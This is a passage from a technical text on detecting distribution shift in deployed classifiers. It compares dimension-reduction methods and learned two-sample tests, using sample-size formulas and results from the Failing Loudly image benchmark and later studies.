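Going from 3,072 dimensions to 32 therefore reduces the required sample size if the projection retains more than about 10% of Ψ², or 12% by the fuller power formula. Retaining half of Ψ² reduces the required sample size from 398/Ψ² to about 95/Ψ², while retaining only 1% raises it to about 4,800/Ψ².

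With a linear map, r can't exceed 1. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright, 2011) uses a matrix inequality showing that, for any covariance Σ, no linear map can increase δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. This quantity equals Ψ² when Σ = σ²I.

Nonlinear maps don't have this limit. In the earlier example of 384 correlated pairs, Ψ = 0, but multiplying the two features in each pair turns the change in correlation into a large mean shift. Classifiers and embedding models are nonlinear, so they can produce the same kind of gain.

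The engineer should fit the map on data from neither sample, as Rabanser and colleagues did by fitting on training images and testing on other images. Fitting the map to the reference sample alone breaks the exchangeability that a permutation test requires, because the map then depends on only one of the two samples.

### Random projections

A random projection's k directions don't depend on the data. When all features have equal variance, Lopes and colleagues show that the projection retains k/d of Ψ² on average. This is always below the break-even share √(k/d), so the projection loses more power than it gains. Projecting from 3,072 dimensions to 32 retains about 1% of Ψ², when breaking even would require 10%, and raises the number of inputs the Chen-Qin test needs from 398/Ψ² to about 4,600/Ψ². Even a lucky draw retains little more, since the retained share has a standard deviation of only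 about a quarter of a percentage point.

This is consistent with the well-known result that random projections approximately preserve lengths, because they do so only after rescaling by √(d/k), which enlarges the noise by the same factor.

Random projection increases the number of inputs needed by less when features are correlated. Lopes and colleagues define the effective dimension of the data as d_eff = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²). It equals d for uncorrelated features of equal variance and is close to 1 when a single direction holds nearly all the variance. If the component variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, d_eff is about 32 at d = 768. Averaged over random projections with k much smaller than d, the Chen-Qin test needs about √(1 + d_eff/k) times as many inputs as it does without projection. With d_eff = k = 32, this factor is 1.4, which is much smaller than for uncorrelated features, but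 the test still needs more inputs than it would without projection.

To gain from projecting the inputs, Lopes and colleagues then switch to Hotelling's test, which needs an estimate of the covariance matrix. Projecting to k dimensions makes that matrix small enough to estimate. They recommend setting k to about half the total number of inputs, which is n when each sample has n inputs. In simulations with 200 features and 50 inputs per sample, this was the best of the five choices tested when all variances were equal and close to the best when the variances fell off quickly.

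Suppose 768 features have eight directions with variance 95 and 760 with variance 1, so each group holds half of the total variance. The table gives the approximate sample sizes needed to detect a shift of length 1 in a random direction, calculated from the weak-shift power formulas.

| Inputs per sample | All variances equal to 1 | Eight directions with variance 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen-Qin test, all features | 195 | 1,900 |
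| Hotelling's test, all features | 466 | 467 |
| Random projection, then Hotelling's test | 390 | 390 |

The projected test needs twice as many inputs as the Chen-Qin test in the first case and about a fifth as many in the second. Most of this reversal comes from Hotelling's weighting, since the Hotelling test also needs fewer inputs than Chen-Qin in the second case without projection. Projection reduces the number further, by a smaller amount, and makes the test usable with windows too small for the full covariance matrix.

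Lopes and colleagues prove that their test beats Chen-Qin's when the total number of inputs exceeds a constant times the effective dimension. The constant is at least 4 and grows quickly as k approaches d. This condition is far from necessary, since their test also beats Chen-Qin's in the example above, which doesn't meet it.

Random projections also hide changes in the shape of individual features' distributions. Each projection is a weighted sum of many features, so it tends to be nearly Gaussian whatever the features' own distributions are. Lopes and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps Hotelling's threshold accurate. But in the earlier example of Gaussian features that become coin flips, the projections look almost the same before and after the change, which the L1 energy distance detects easily in the original features.

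### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the reference data vary most and keeps the first k. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 components, which held about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. But the variance in the reference data is the noise that makes a shift harder to detect, so a high percentage means that PCA has kept most of the noise.

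When the components have unequal variances, the noise in the Chen-Qin statistic is proportional to √tr(Σ²), the square root of the sum of the squared component variances. Each component that PCA keeps has at least as much variance as any it discards, so if the kept components hold a share v of the total variance, they hold at least a share v of the sum of squares. At least √v of the noise therefore remains, or 89% when v = 80%. PCA then makes a test of means more sensitive only if it keeps more than 89% of the squared length of the shift, compared with 10% in the equal-variance case. A shift in a random direction has about 1% of its squared length in the first 32 components.

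PCA works well when the shift follows the main patterns of variation. A brighter lamp changes nearly all pixels together, and one component can capture most of that change. A per-feature test then has more power because the signal is concentrated and the test corrects for 32 comparisons instead of 3,072.

Fine-grained noise is almost undetectable after PCA. Let s² be the average variance of a pixel value. If PCA keeps 32 components that hold 80% of the variance, their variances average 77s², while those of the discarded components average 0.2s². Independent sensor noise with variance 0.1s² raises a typical pixel's variance by 10% and a typical discarded component's by 50%, but a typical kept component's by only 0.13%. The number of inputs needed to detect a small change in variance grows with the inverse square of the relative change, so detecting the noise in one kept component takes about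 5,900 times as many inputs as detecting it in one pixel.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input to a short code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from that code. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. A monitor then tests only the codes. Because the encoder is nonlinear, it can fit a curved surface of images, which PCA can only approximate with a flat one.

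The encoder learns mainly to preserve the features that contribute most to the reconstruction error. A sticker that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a 32 by 32 picture affects less than 1% of the pixels, so an encoder that compresses the picture to 32 numbers may leave it out. If stickers start to appear on every traffic sign, the codes may hardly change even though a classifier's decisions do.

Rabanser and colleagues also tried an autoencoder with random, untrained weights, and when tested with MMD it did at least as well as the trained one. An untrained convolutional encoder is a kind of nonlinear random projection that combines neighbouring pixels rather than scattered ones. Neighbouring pixels tend to change together when an image moves or rotates, which may be why the encoder's output retains more of such a shift than an ordinary random projection does.

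### Classifier outputs

The deployed classifier also reduces dimension. A ten-class model outputs ten probabilities for each picture, and a monitor can test these instead of the pixels. Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced this method in 2018 as black-box shift detection, where "black box" means that the monitor needs only the model's outputs.

The original theory covers label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The distribution of predicted classes then equals the confusion matrix times the distribution of true classes. Each column of this matrix lists how often the model predicts each class for inputs from one true class. If the matrix is invertible, any change in the true proportions changes the predicted ones.

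For example, suppose a two-class model is right 90% of the time on each class, and the share of cats rises from 50% to 60%. The share of cat predictions rises only from 50% to 58%, because the model's errors shrink the change by a fifth. Detecting it takes about 480 inputs per sample, compared with 310 for a perfect classifier, regardless of the number of pixels. If the model can't tell two classes apart at all, its confusion matrix isn't invertible, and a shift between those classes leaves the predictions unchanged.

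Other shifts can also change the model's outputs. For example, blur or noise usually alters its confidence even when the class proportions stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method worked well on many shifts that violate the label-shift assumption.

Classifier outputs discard everything that doesn't affect the classification. This is often useful, because a change of background that leaves every prediction intact may not need an alarm, but it can also hide a serious failure. Suppose fox images replace half of the dog images in the input, and the model labels them "dog" with its usual confidence. The output distribution stays the same, but half of the "dog" predictions are now wrong.

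### The *Failing Loudly* benchmark

Rabanser and colleagues compared these representations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. PCA, random projection and both autoencoders reduced each image to 32 numbers. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on the original, unshifted data. The main results cover ten simulated shifts:

- Gaussian pixel noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100.
- Combined rotation, translation and zoom at three strengths, from 10 degrees, 5% and 10% up to 90 degrees, 40% and 40%.
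- Adversarial changes, which alter pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.
- Removal of some or all images of one class.
- Medium image changes combined with removal of one class.
- Medium image changes in a window that contains only one class.

They applied each shift to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, with five random splits of the data, and tested windows of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% significance level. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because it takes so much computation. Each average below therefore covers 300 runs, and differences of a few percentage points mean little.

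| Representation | Per-feature, 10 images | Per-feature, 100 | Per-feature, 1,000 | Per-feature, 10,000 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% | 28% | 55% |
| Principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% | 38% | 55% |
| Random projection | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% | 31% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% | 43% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% | 38% | 59% |
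| Classifier probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% | 35% | 50% |

Per-feature tests on the classifier's probabilities did best at every sample size. At 1,000 images they detected 70% of cases, compared with 54% for the same tests on raw pixels. With MMD, the untrained autoencoder did best, at 61% compared with 55% for raw pixels.

At 1,000 images, PCA did no better than raw pixels with either test, which fits the 89% break-even share. At 10,000 images it did worse, detecting 63% of cases compared with 72% for raw pixels. With that much data, the tests can detect faint changes in raw pixels that the 32 components do not retain. Pixel noise is probably one such change, because it barely alters those components. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a reduction can hide a shift completely, but they expect this to be very rare unless someone designs the shift that way. The PCA result suggests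 that partial loss is common enough to affect the averages.

Reducing the dimension helped most when the samples were very small. With ten images in each sample, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on raw pixels, corrected for multiple comparisons, detects a shift only if the two samples' values don't overlap at all on some pixel, which is a gap of 1 between their empirical distribution functions. With 32 features, a gap of 0.9 on one feature is enough, and with ten classifier probabilities, a gap of 0.8 on one of them is enough.

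Turning the probabilities into a single predicted class discards the model's confidence. A chi-squared test on the predicted classes detected 22% of cases at 100 images and 46% at 1,000, compared with 47% and 70% for the full probabilities.

The strength of the shift mattered more than the representation. The next table gives detection rates for per-feature tests on classifier probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues count class removal and the weakest levels of noise and image change as small shifts, and adversarial images and the middle levels of noise and image change as medium shifts.

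| Strength of shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Detection of large shifts reached 80% at 100 images, while detection of medium shifts was still below 80% at 10,000. These averages mix cases the test nearly always detects with cases it nearly always misses, so a rate of 54% doesn't mean 54% power against a typical shift.

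Class removal shows how such an average arises. If the classifier is nearly perfect, removing a class that makes up 10% of the data creates a gap of 0.10 between the distributions of that class's predicted probability. With ten tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, detecting that gap takes about 600 images per sample. Removing half of the class creates a gap of 0.047, which takes about 2,700 images to detect, and removing a tenth of it takes about 72,000. Only the first of these three removals should therefore be detectable at 1,000 images, and only the first two at 10,000, for average detection rates of about a third and two thirds. The observed rates were 40% and 70%.

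Adversarial images show why the representation should match the shift. Per-feature tests on classifier probabilities detected these images in 83% of runs at 1,000 images, because an attack that changes the classifier's decisions also changes these probabilities. When Pullu and colleagues tested raw CIFAR-10 pixels instead, the per-feature test detected none of these shifts and MMD detected only 7%.

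The same reproduction suggests that the benchmark overstates how well random projections work. For three methods, Pullu and colleagues came within 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points of the published rates on average. But for per-feature tests on random projections at 1,000 images, their rate was roughly 41% instead of 55%, and they couldn't fully explain the gap. When noise affected every image, the median p-value after random projection was still 0.071 at 1,000 images, while the median for tests on the raw pixels had fallen below 0.05 at 50 images.

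Averaging the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 hides a large difference between the two datasets. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every combination of an image change and a label change on MNIST, but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested some data without adding a shift, and found that the official training and test sets of MNIST differ, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A reference sample and a window can therefore differ before deployment starts, unless the engineer splits the data at random. In another experiment, the tests correctly detected a shift between photographs of objects taken from two different ranges of angles, but the shift was harmless because the classifier remained accurate on the new angles.

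### Why per-feature tests kept up with MMD

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that corrected per-feature tests did about as well as MMD. With 1,000 images, the two differed by at most one percentage point on raw pixels, principal components and random projections.

Correcting for 32 tests only about doubles the number of inputs needed to detect a given gap, and correcting for ten raises it by about 60%. MMD can also detect changes in the dependence between dimensions, but with the median heuristic this rarely helps in a window of 1,000 images.

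The averages also depend on the mix of shifts in the benchmark. In the reproduction, per-pixel tests were better at detecting noise and MMD on raw pixels was better at detecting class removal, so more label shifts would have favoured MMD.

On classifier probabilities, the per-feature tests did better, with 70% compared with 50%. The kernel bandwidth probably explains the gap. A confident classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the probability vectors of two pictures from different classes are about √2 apart, and the median heuristic sets the bandwidth near that distance. A drop in confidence from 99.9% to 98% is tiny on this scale. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the order of the values, so it can detect a consistent drop of any size.

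### Embeddings from large pretrained models

A network trained on a large general collection turns each input into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. The engineer doesn't have to train anything, and the embedding usually retains more than a ten-class output does. But going from 3,072 pixel values to the 768 numbers of ViT-B/16 reduces the dimension only fourfold. By the break-even rule, a linear map with the same reduction would have to retain half of Ψ². Embeddings help mainly because they can turn complicated changes in pixels or words into mean shifts.

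Almansour and Tonguz took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on aerial photographs, and ran their window tests on the resulting features. Small windows were useful there, but the shift was large.

An embedding can't contain information the model never receives. Many text encoders of BERT's generation read only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a change confined to the end of long documents leaves the embeddings identical. An image model that shrinks every picture to a fixed size loses fine detail. Training can also remove information. If a model learned to give the same embedding to a picture and a recoloured copy, a fault in a camera's colour balance may barely change the embeddings.

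Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, measured how many embeddings kernel tests need to detect a change. They used 2,048-dimensional Inception network features of CIFAR-10 and STL-10 images, and music and audio embeddings with 128 to 2,048 dimensions. In each run they drew two separate samples, transformed one and ran a permutation test at the 5% level. The table shows the results with 780 inputs per sample, usually from 20 runs per setting.

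| Change to the embeddings | Gaussian kernel, default bandwidth | Cubic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift by 10% of the data's radius | every run | every run |
| Contraction towards the mean by 10% | every run | 0% to 30% of runs |
| Rotation that keeps the mean and total variance | 5% to 20% of runs | 0% to 15% of runs |

The radius is the square root of the total variance, so this mean shift isn't small. For 768 uncorrelated features of equal variance, it would give Ψ = 2.8. If the effective dimension is 250, about 45 inputs per sample would be enough to detect it, according to the Chen-Qin formula. The rotation moved the data at least as far as the mean shift did, by a Wasserstein distance, but was much harder to detect. This agrees with the theory that wide kernels respond first to means and total variance.

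More data or a narrower kernel restored the test's power. On CIFAR-10 features, the default kernel detected the rotation in 3 of 20 runs with 780 inputs and in every run with 10,000. A kernel with a bandwidth of about a third of the median distance detected it in every run with 2,500 or more inputs. On music and audio embeddings, the narrower kernel needed only 780 inputs.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski then reduced the image features further and repeated the rotation experiment with 780 inputs. The last column shows results for MMDAgg, which combines MMD tests that use many different Gaussian and Laplace kernels and corrects for the repeated testing.

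| Representation | Default bandwidth | Narrow bandwidth | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 features | 15% | 52% | 100% |
| 512 principal components | 15% | 65% | 75% |
| 128 principal components | 15% | 80% | 45% |
| 16 principal components | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 256 random projections | 10% | 45% | 30% |
| 64 random projections | 15% | 45% | 30% |

Reducing 2,048 dimensions to 16 barely helped the default kernel, so having too many features isn't the only reason it performs poorly. PCA seems to have helped the narrow Gaussian kernel, but random projections did not. The table is only a rough guide to how reduction affects one fixed shift, because the experiment appears to apply a new rotation to the data in each reduced space and most of the rates come from 20 runs.

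MMDAgg did best on the full features because of its Laplace kernels, which use the L1 distance. One such kernel alone detected the rotation in all 20 runs, but the same kernel with Euclidean distance detected it in only 5. After reduction to 64 principal components, the L1 kernel detected it in only 2. Inception features can't be negative and many are close to zero, so a rotation probably gives individual features distributions that real images never produce. PCA mixes the features, which hides this difference. The L1 kernel's success may therefore not carry over to natural shifts.

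Natural differences may be easier to detect. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared the outputs of several music, audio and image generators with real data, and in some cases with each other. With 780 inputs per sample, the default Gaussian kernel detected every difference in every run. These differences included large changes in the mean. When they instead removed half of one of the sample's ten clusters, chosen so that the mean hardly moved, every method they tried usually missed the change.

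Testing on a learned representation can also detect subtle natural shifts. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related inputs close together and unrelated ones far apart. Its test distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection whose curators tried to match the original as closely as possible. Classifiers lose accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, so a monitor should catch this shift. The same method found only a small deviation in CIFAR-5m, which contains about five million images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

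*ASK-NN* (2026) compares human-written and machine-generated documents using embeddings from a multilingual encoder. Its nearest-neighbour test missed the difference less often as the samples grew. But on these embeddings, the original version's false-alarm rate could depart from its nominal level, and a modified version was needed to keep it close. An engineer who moves a test from simulated data to real embeddings should therefore check the false-alarm rate on pairs of unshifted samples, or set the threshold by permutation.

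## Tests that learn where the samples differ

An engineer who compresses the inputs before testing has to decide in advance which features to keep. A learned test makes that decision from the data. It uses part of each sample to learn how the two differ, and the rest to check whether the difference is due to chance. This can reveal changes that nobody anticipated, but it leaves fewer inputs for the check.

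### The classifier two-sample test

The simplest learned test trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart:

1. Label every reference input 0 and every window input 1.
2. Set half of each sample aside, and train a classifier to predict the labels of the other half.
3. Have the classifier guess the labels of the held-out inputs. Calculate the share of correct guesses in each sample and average the two shares.
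4. Report a shift if this accuracy is significantly above 50%.

If P = Q, the labels are arbitrary, and any classifier has an expected accuracy of 50% on held-out inputs. It can do much better on its training inputs, because a large network can memorise them. Averaging the accuracies on the two samples matters when the samples differ in size. With 10,000 reference images and 100 window images, a classifier that always guesses "reference" is correct on about 99% of all images, but its average accuracy is 50%, because it scores 100% on the reference images and 0% on the window images.

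Suppose there are M held-out inputs in total, half from each sample, and the classifier's true accuracy is 0.5 + γ. Without a shift, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√M. The threshold for a 5% level is 1.645 of these above 50%, and 80% power requires the true accuracy to be another 0.842 above the threshold. Solving for M gives

M ≈ 6.2/(4γ²)

A classifier that is right 60% of the time therefore needs about 155 held-out inputs in total. One that is right 55% of the time needs about 620, and one that is right 51% of the time needs about 15,500. The formula doesn't include the dimension of the inputs, so dimension affects the number needed only through the accuracy that the classifier can reach.

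When samples are very small, the test detects a shift only if the classifier makes almost no errors. With ten inputs per sample, training on five from each leaves ten to classify. A binomial test at the 5% level then requires at least nine correct guesses, because eight or more occur by luck 5.5% of the time.

*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to set the threshold by permutation. One keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the held-out labels, which takes almost no time. The other shuffles all the labels and retrains the classifier each time, so 999 shuffles require 999 extra training runs. Both methods keep the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level at any sample size.

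### What training costs

The classifier's accuracy depends on how much data it was trained on. For a mean shift with covariance σ²I, a natural classifier assigns each input to the nearer of the two sample means. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, quote a formula for its expected accuracy after training on t inputs from each sample:

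Φ( (Ψ/2) / √(1 + 2d/(tΨ²)) )

Combining this with the formula for M gives the total number of samples needed. The table shows this total for 768 features and a shift of Ψ = 1.

| Training inputs per sample | Accuracy | Held-out inputs per sample | Total per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.5% | 618 | 668 |
| 100 | 54.9% | 320 | 420 |
| 200 | 56.7% | 170 | 370 |
| 500 | 59.8% | 81 | 581 |
| None, means already known | 69.1% | 21 | 21 |

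The classifier test needs the fewest inputs, about 366 per sample, when half of the data is used to train the classifier and the other half to test it. The Chen-Qin test needs 203 per sample for the same shift. With this split, the classifier is right only 56% of the time, too rarely to be useful for sorting individual inputs. The classifier test still has 80% power because it only has to show that the accuracy isn't 50%.

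Kim and colleagues prove that this loss is a constant factor. As n and d grow together and the shift is weak, a test based on the accuracy of a linear classifier needs √π, or about 1.77, times as many inputs as the corresponding test of means. The 2016 paper had implied about 2.5 because it used twice the correct variance for the held-out accuracy. The factor of 1.77 holds for several linear classifiers, including ones that estimate each feature's variance from the data. The factor is smaller for heavy-tailed distributions, and approaches 1.33 for t-distributions as the degrees of freedom fall towards four.

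Splitting the data accounts for a factor of √2 in the loss. The Chen-Qin statistic averages inner products over all pairs of inputs, but a linear score trained on one half and applied to the other uses only pairs with one input from each half. That is half the pairs, so the noise is √2 times as large. Turning the scores into guesses of 0 or 1 accounts for the remaining factor of √(π/2), or about 1.25.

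| Inputs per sample, times Ψ² | d = 768 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen-Qin test, no split | 203 | 398 |
| Linear classifier, average scores | 288 | 564 |
| Linear classifier, accuracy | 365 | 711 |

An uneven split needs more samples in this setting. Training on 80% of the data requires 25% more samples than an even split, and training on 90% requires 67% more. Kim and colleagues prove that the even split is best when the covariance is known, but they leave open whether this holds when the classifier has to estimate the full covariance matrix. No such theorem exists for neural networks, where an even split is mainly a convention.

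More generally, the power of the test tends to one for any classifier whose accuracy stays above 50% by a fixed margin as n and d grow. This result doesn't establish how many training inputs a network needs to reach that margin, which is usually what an engineer wants to know.

### Keeping the scores

*Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (Cheng and Cloninger, 2019) bases its test on the classifier's logit, the logarithm of the ratio of its two class probabilities, rather than on its guesses. The statistic is the difference between the average logit over the held-out reference inputs and the average over the window. With unlimited training data and a flexible enough network, the logit of an input x approaches log(p(x)/q(x)), where p and q are the two densities. An input that is 100 times likelier under one distribution therefore affects the statistic much more than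 one that is slightly likelier, whereas an accuracy test counts each as one guess.

One example in the paper compares a standard normal variable with a mixture in which 8% of the values come from a narrow bump around 3. The calculated signal-to-noise ratios for three ideal score functions are 0.271 for the logit, 0.259 for the hard guess, and 0.208 for the function that MMD implicitly uses with the median heuristic. Tests using these functions need roughly 84, 92 and 144 held-out inputs per sample, respectively, to reach 80% power.

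With perfect training, the logit test needs only about 9% fewer samples than a test on hard guesses in this example. In their simulations with trained networks, the logit test had its clearest advantage on the same example. This is probably because small training errors move the boundary between the classes, which reverses the guesses for borderline inputs but barely changes their logits.

The simulations also show that splitting the data can weaken a test. When only the mean or variance of a normal variable changed, MMD tests that used all the data did better than the network tests, which had to set aside half for training. On the mixture, the logit test did better than the MMD tests once the two samples together had more than 200 values.

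Cheng and Cloninger then ran the tests on handwritten digits, mixing images from a generative model into one of the samples. With at least 300 images in total, both network tests clearly beat MMD, and the logit test had the highest power throughout. With a generator that produced more realistic digits, MMD had almost no power with up to 500 images in total, but the logit test could still detect the difference.

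The scores also show which inputs changed. In one run, 100 of the 250 held-out images in the mixed sample were generated. About 90 of the 100 images that the network scored as most suspicious were generated, compared with about 60 of the 100 chosen by MMD with a tuned bandwidth. After an alarm, an engineer can often see what went wrong by looking at the highest-scoring inputs.

Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, also argue for using probabilities. The likelihood ratio between the two distributions equals the odds the classifier assigns, times a known constant. A test built on these probabilities therefore approximates the likelihood ratio test, and they expect that in large samples it will avoid the information loss of an accuracy test.

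### Training for power

Does a network trained in the ordinary way give the most powerful test? Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, show that it does if training succeeds. They consider tests that average some score h over each held-out sample and compare the two averages. The power depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, which is the difference between the true averages divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, apart from a factor for sample size. For equal samples with labels 0 and 1, the squared prediction error of the best rescaled version of h is

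L = (1/4)/(1 + SNR²)

The squared error is 0.25 for an uninformative score and falls as the signal-to-noise ratio rises, so minimising it maximises the test's power. The best possible score is the probability that an input came from one sample rather than the other, so ordinary training with a log loss has the same ideal solution.

The formula also gives the sample size needed for a given validation error. A test based on a learned score needs about 6.2/SNR² held-out inputs in total for 80% power. If the squared error is 0.2475, which is 1% below the chance level of 0.25, SNR² is 0.0101 and the test needs about 612 inputs. A test based on a classifier with 55% accuracy needs the same number.

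Kübler and colleagues use this equivalence to do the training with AutoML, software that tries many kinds of model, tunes them and combines the best. The engineer sets only a time limit, which defaulted to five minutes in their experiments. If the samples differ in size, the training has to give more weight to inputs from the smaller one.

### When hard guesses are enough

Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, found that accuracy tests come close to the minimax rate, the best possible in the worst case, for smooth densities and several other classes of distributions. They had expected hard guesses to waste too much information. In the simplest case, where each input falls into one of a fixed number of boxes, the classifier labels each box with the sample that had more training inputs in it.

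This is compatible with the loss that Kim and colleagues measured, because a minimax rate ignores constant factors. It also means that accuracy tests are subject to the curse of dimensionality. When the shift is a fine-scale fluctuation in an unknown location, a classifier needs no fewer inputs than any other test.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can need very different numbers of held-out inputs to detect a shift. Suppose one flags 50% of window inputs and 49% of reference inputs as "window", which gives it an accuracy of 50.5%. Detecting the difference takes about 31,000 held-out inputs per sample. Another classifier flags 1.1% of window inputs and 0.1% of reference inputs. Its accuracy is also 50.5%, but it needs only roughly 800 held-out inputs per sample, because a share near zero varies much less by chance than a share near one half. The formula for M assumed that the classifier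 uses both labels about equally often. A permutation threshold automatically accounts for the difference in chance variation.

Gerber and colleagues conclude that engineers should train the classifier for test power rather than accuracy, and that the best classifier may flag very few inputs. Continuous scores can provide some of the same benefit, because a well-trained score is nearly constant for most inputs and changes noticeably only where the distributions clearly differ.

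### Learned kernels

A test can learn a kernel, which scores pairs of inputs, instead of a score for each input. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where this helps. Two distributions, P and Q, have nine clusters in the same places, but every cluster is round in P and each is stretched in its own way in Q. A Gaussian kernel treats every part of the space alike, so no single bandwidth suits all nine clusters, whereas a learned kernel can vary from one cluster to another.

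Their kernel has the form

k(x, y) = [(1 − w)·κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + w]·q(x, y)

where φ is a neural network that turns an input into features, κ is a simple kernel on those features, and q is a simple kernel on the original inputs. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. If it is above zero, the original inputs still influence the result even when φ discards something important.

Training adjusts the network to maximise MMD²/σ₁. Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate under the shift, multiplied by √n. Maximising MMD² alone would be pointless, since multiplying the kernel by a constant raises it without improving the test. For a fixed kernel and large n, the power is approximately

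Φ( √n·MMD²/σ₁ − r/(√n·σ₁) )

where r is the alarm threshold for n times the MMD² estimate. As n grows, the first term dominates, so the kernel with the highest ratio gives the most powerful test. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, training on enough data selects a kernel close to the best in its class.

But σ₁ comes from the classical theory that Huang and colleagues corrected, so it leaves out the noise from pairs of inputs. A kernel that maximises the ratio on a few hundred inputs may therefore not have the highest power at that sample size. A network that reduces the inputs to a few useful features should reduce this problem.

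The test again splits the data, training the kernel on one half and computing the MMD and the permutation threshold on the other. Without the split, the kernel would be fitted to the real labels of the points being tested, so a fair comparison would mean retraining it for every shuffle of those labels.

Classifier tests are special cases of this framework. If the kernel is 1/4 when the classifier labels both inputs "reference" and zero otherwise, the MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50%. If the kernel is the product of the classifier's scores for the two inputs, the MMD equals the difference between the samples' average scores. Both classifier and deep-kernel tests fix the features during training, but a classifier test also fixes the direction of comparison then, while a deep-kernel test finds it from the held-out half.

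Learning a kernel leaves only half the inputs for the test. When the shift is weak, the two samples therefore have to be twice as large as they would be if the engineer had known the kernel from the start. Learning reduces the total only if the test needs less than half as many inputs with the learned kernel as with the default one. That can't happen for a mean shift in uncorrelated features, because the default is already nearly optimal.

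Liu and colleagues found that deep kernels did better than simple kernels and classifier tests in their experiments. Kübler and colleagues dispute that the kernel is the reason. Tests based on a single well-trained score matched or beat the deep kernel on the nine-cluster data and on simulated particle-physics data with few features. The quality of the training may have mattered more than the form of the statistic.

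### Combining kernels without splitting

An engineer can avoid splitting the data by choosing a list of kernels in advance, running a test with each one on all the data, and correcting for multiple tests, as MMDAgg does.

With eleven kernels and a simple Bonferroni correction, each test runs at a level of 0.45%. For a weak shift, reaching 80% power then takes at most about 39% more inputs than the best of the eleven kernels would need alone. The increase is usually smaller, because tests with similar kernels tend to reject together. By comparison, splitting the data to choose a kernel doubles the number of inputs needed.

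In the earlier example of 768 features correlated in pairs, MMD needed 130 inputs per sample at the best of three bandwidths. Using half the data to find that bandwidth would raise the requirement to at least 260 per sample, compared with about 160 for running all three on all the data. Splitting the data just to tune a bandwidth is therefore inefficient in this case, and learning a kernel justifies the split only if the kernel can do something that no kernel on a short list can.

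MMD-FUSE is similar but combines the kernels into one statistic with a smooth maximum, and compares that statistic with its values when the sample labels are shuffled. Both methods can also use features learned from the pooled inputs, as long as the features are trained without the sample labels. Shuffling the labels then leaves the features unchanged, so the permutation threshold remains exact without splitting the data. But such features describe how the inputs vary in general, so they may leave out whatever distinguishes the two samples, just as principal components can.

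### Learned tests on the image benchmark

Kübler and colleagues ran several of these tests on the simulated MNIST and CIFAR-10 shifts from *Failing Loudly*. The original benchmark included a classifier two-sample test on raw pixels, under the name "domain classifier". The table shows average detection rates by the number of images in each sample before any split.

| Test | 20 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
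|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original domain classifier | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| AutoML, hard guesses | 14% | 43% | 59% | 86% |
| AutoML, scores | 24% | 46% | 67% | 87% |
| Deep kernel | 19% | 36% | 56% | 65% |
| MMDAgg | 28% | 43% | 58% | 79% |
| Per-feature tests on raw pixels | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Per-feature tests on classifier probabilities | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

At 100 images, the original domain classifier detected 21% of cases, while per-feature tests on the same pixels detected 36% without any training. The gap had almost closed at 1,000 images. This fits the expectation that needing training puts a test at a disadvantage when samples are small, since 50 images per sample are very few for learning how two collections of photographs differ.

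The AutoML test with hard guesses used the same kind of statistic and the same split as the original classifier, but detected twice as many cases at 100 images. Much of the original classifier's weakness therefore came from its fixed architecture rather than the split. At 10,000 images, it still detected 19 percentage points fewer cases.

Tests using scores did at least as well as tests using hard guesses at every sample size. The advantage was eight percentage points at 1,000 images and only one at 10,000, where both tests already detected most shifts. The AutoML test performed almost equally well when it trained with a classification loss instead of squared error, as the theory predicts.

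MMDAgg did slightly better than the AutoML scores with 10 to 50 images and slightly worse with 100. With 500 images, the AutoML scores detected shift in 62% of cases, compared with 52% for MMDAgg. The deep kernel did worse than MMDAgg at every sample size from 20 upwards, so its learned features didn't make up for losing half the data.

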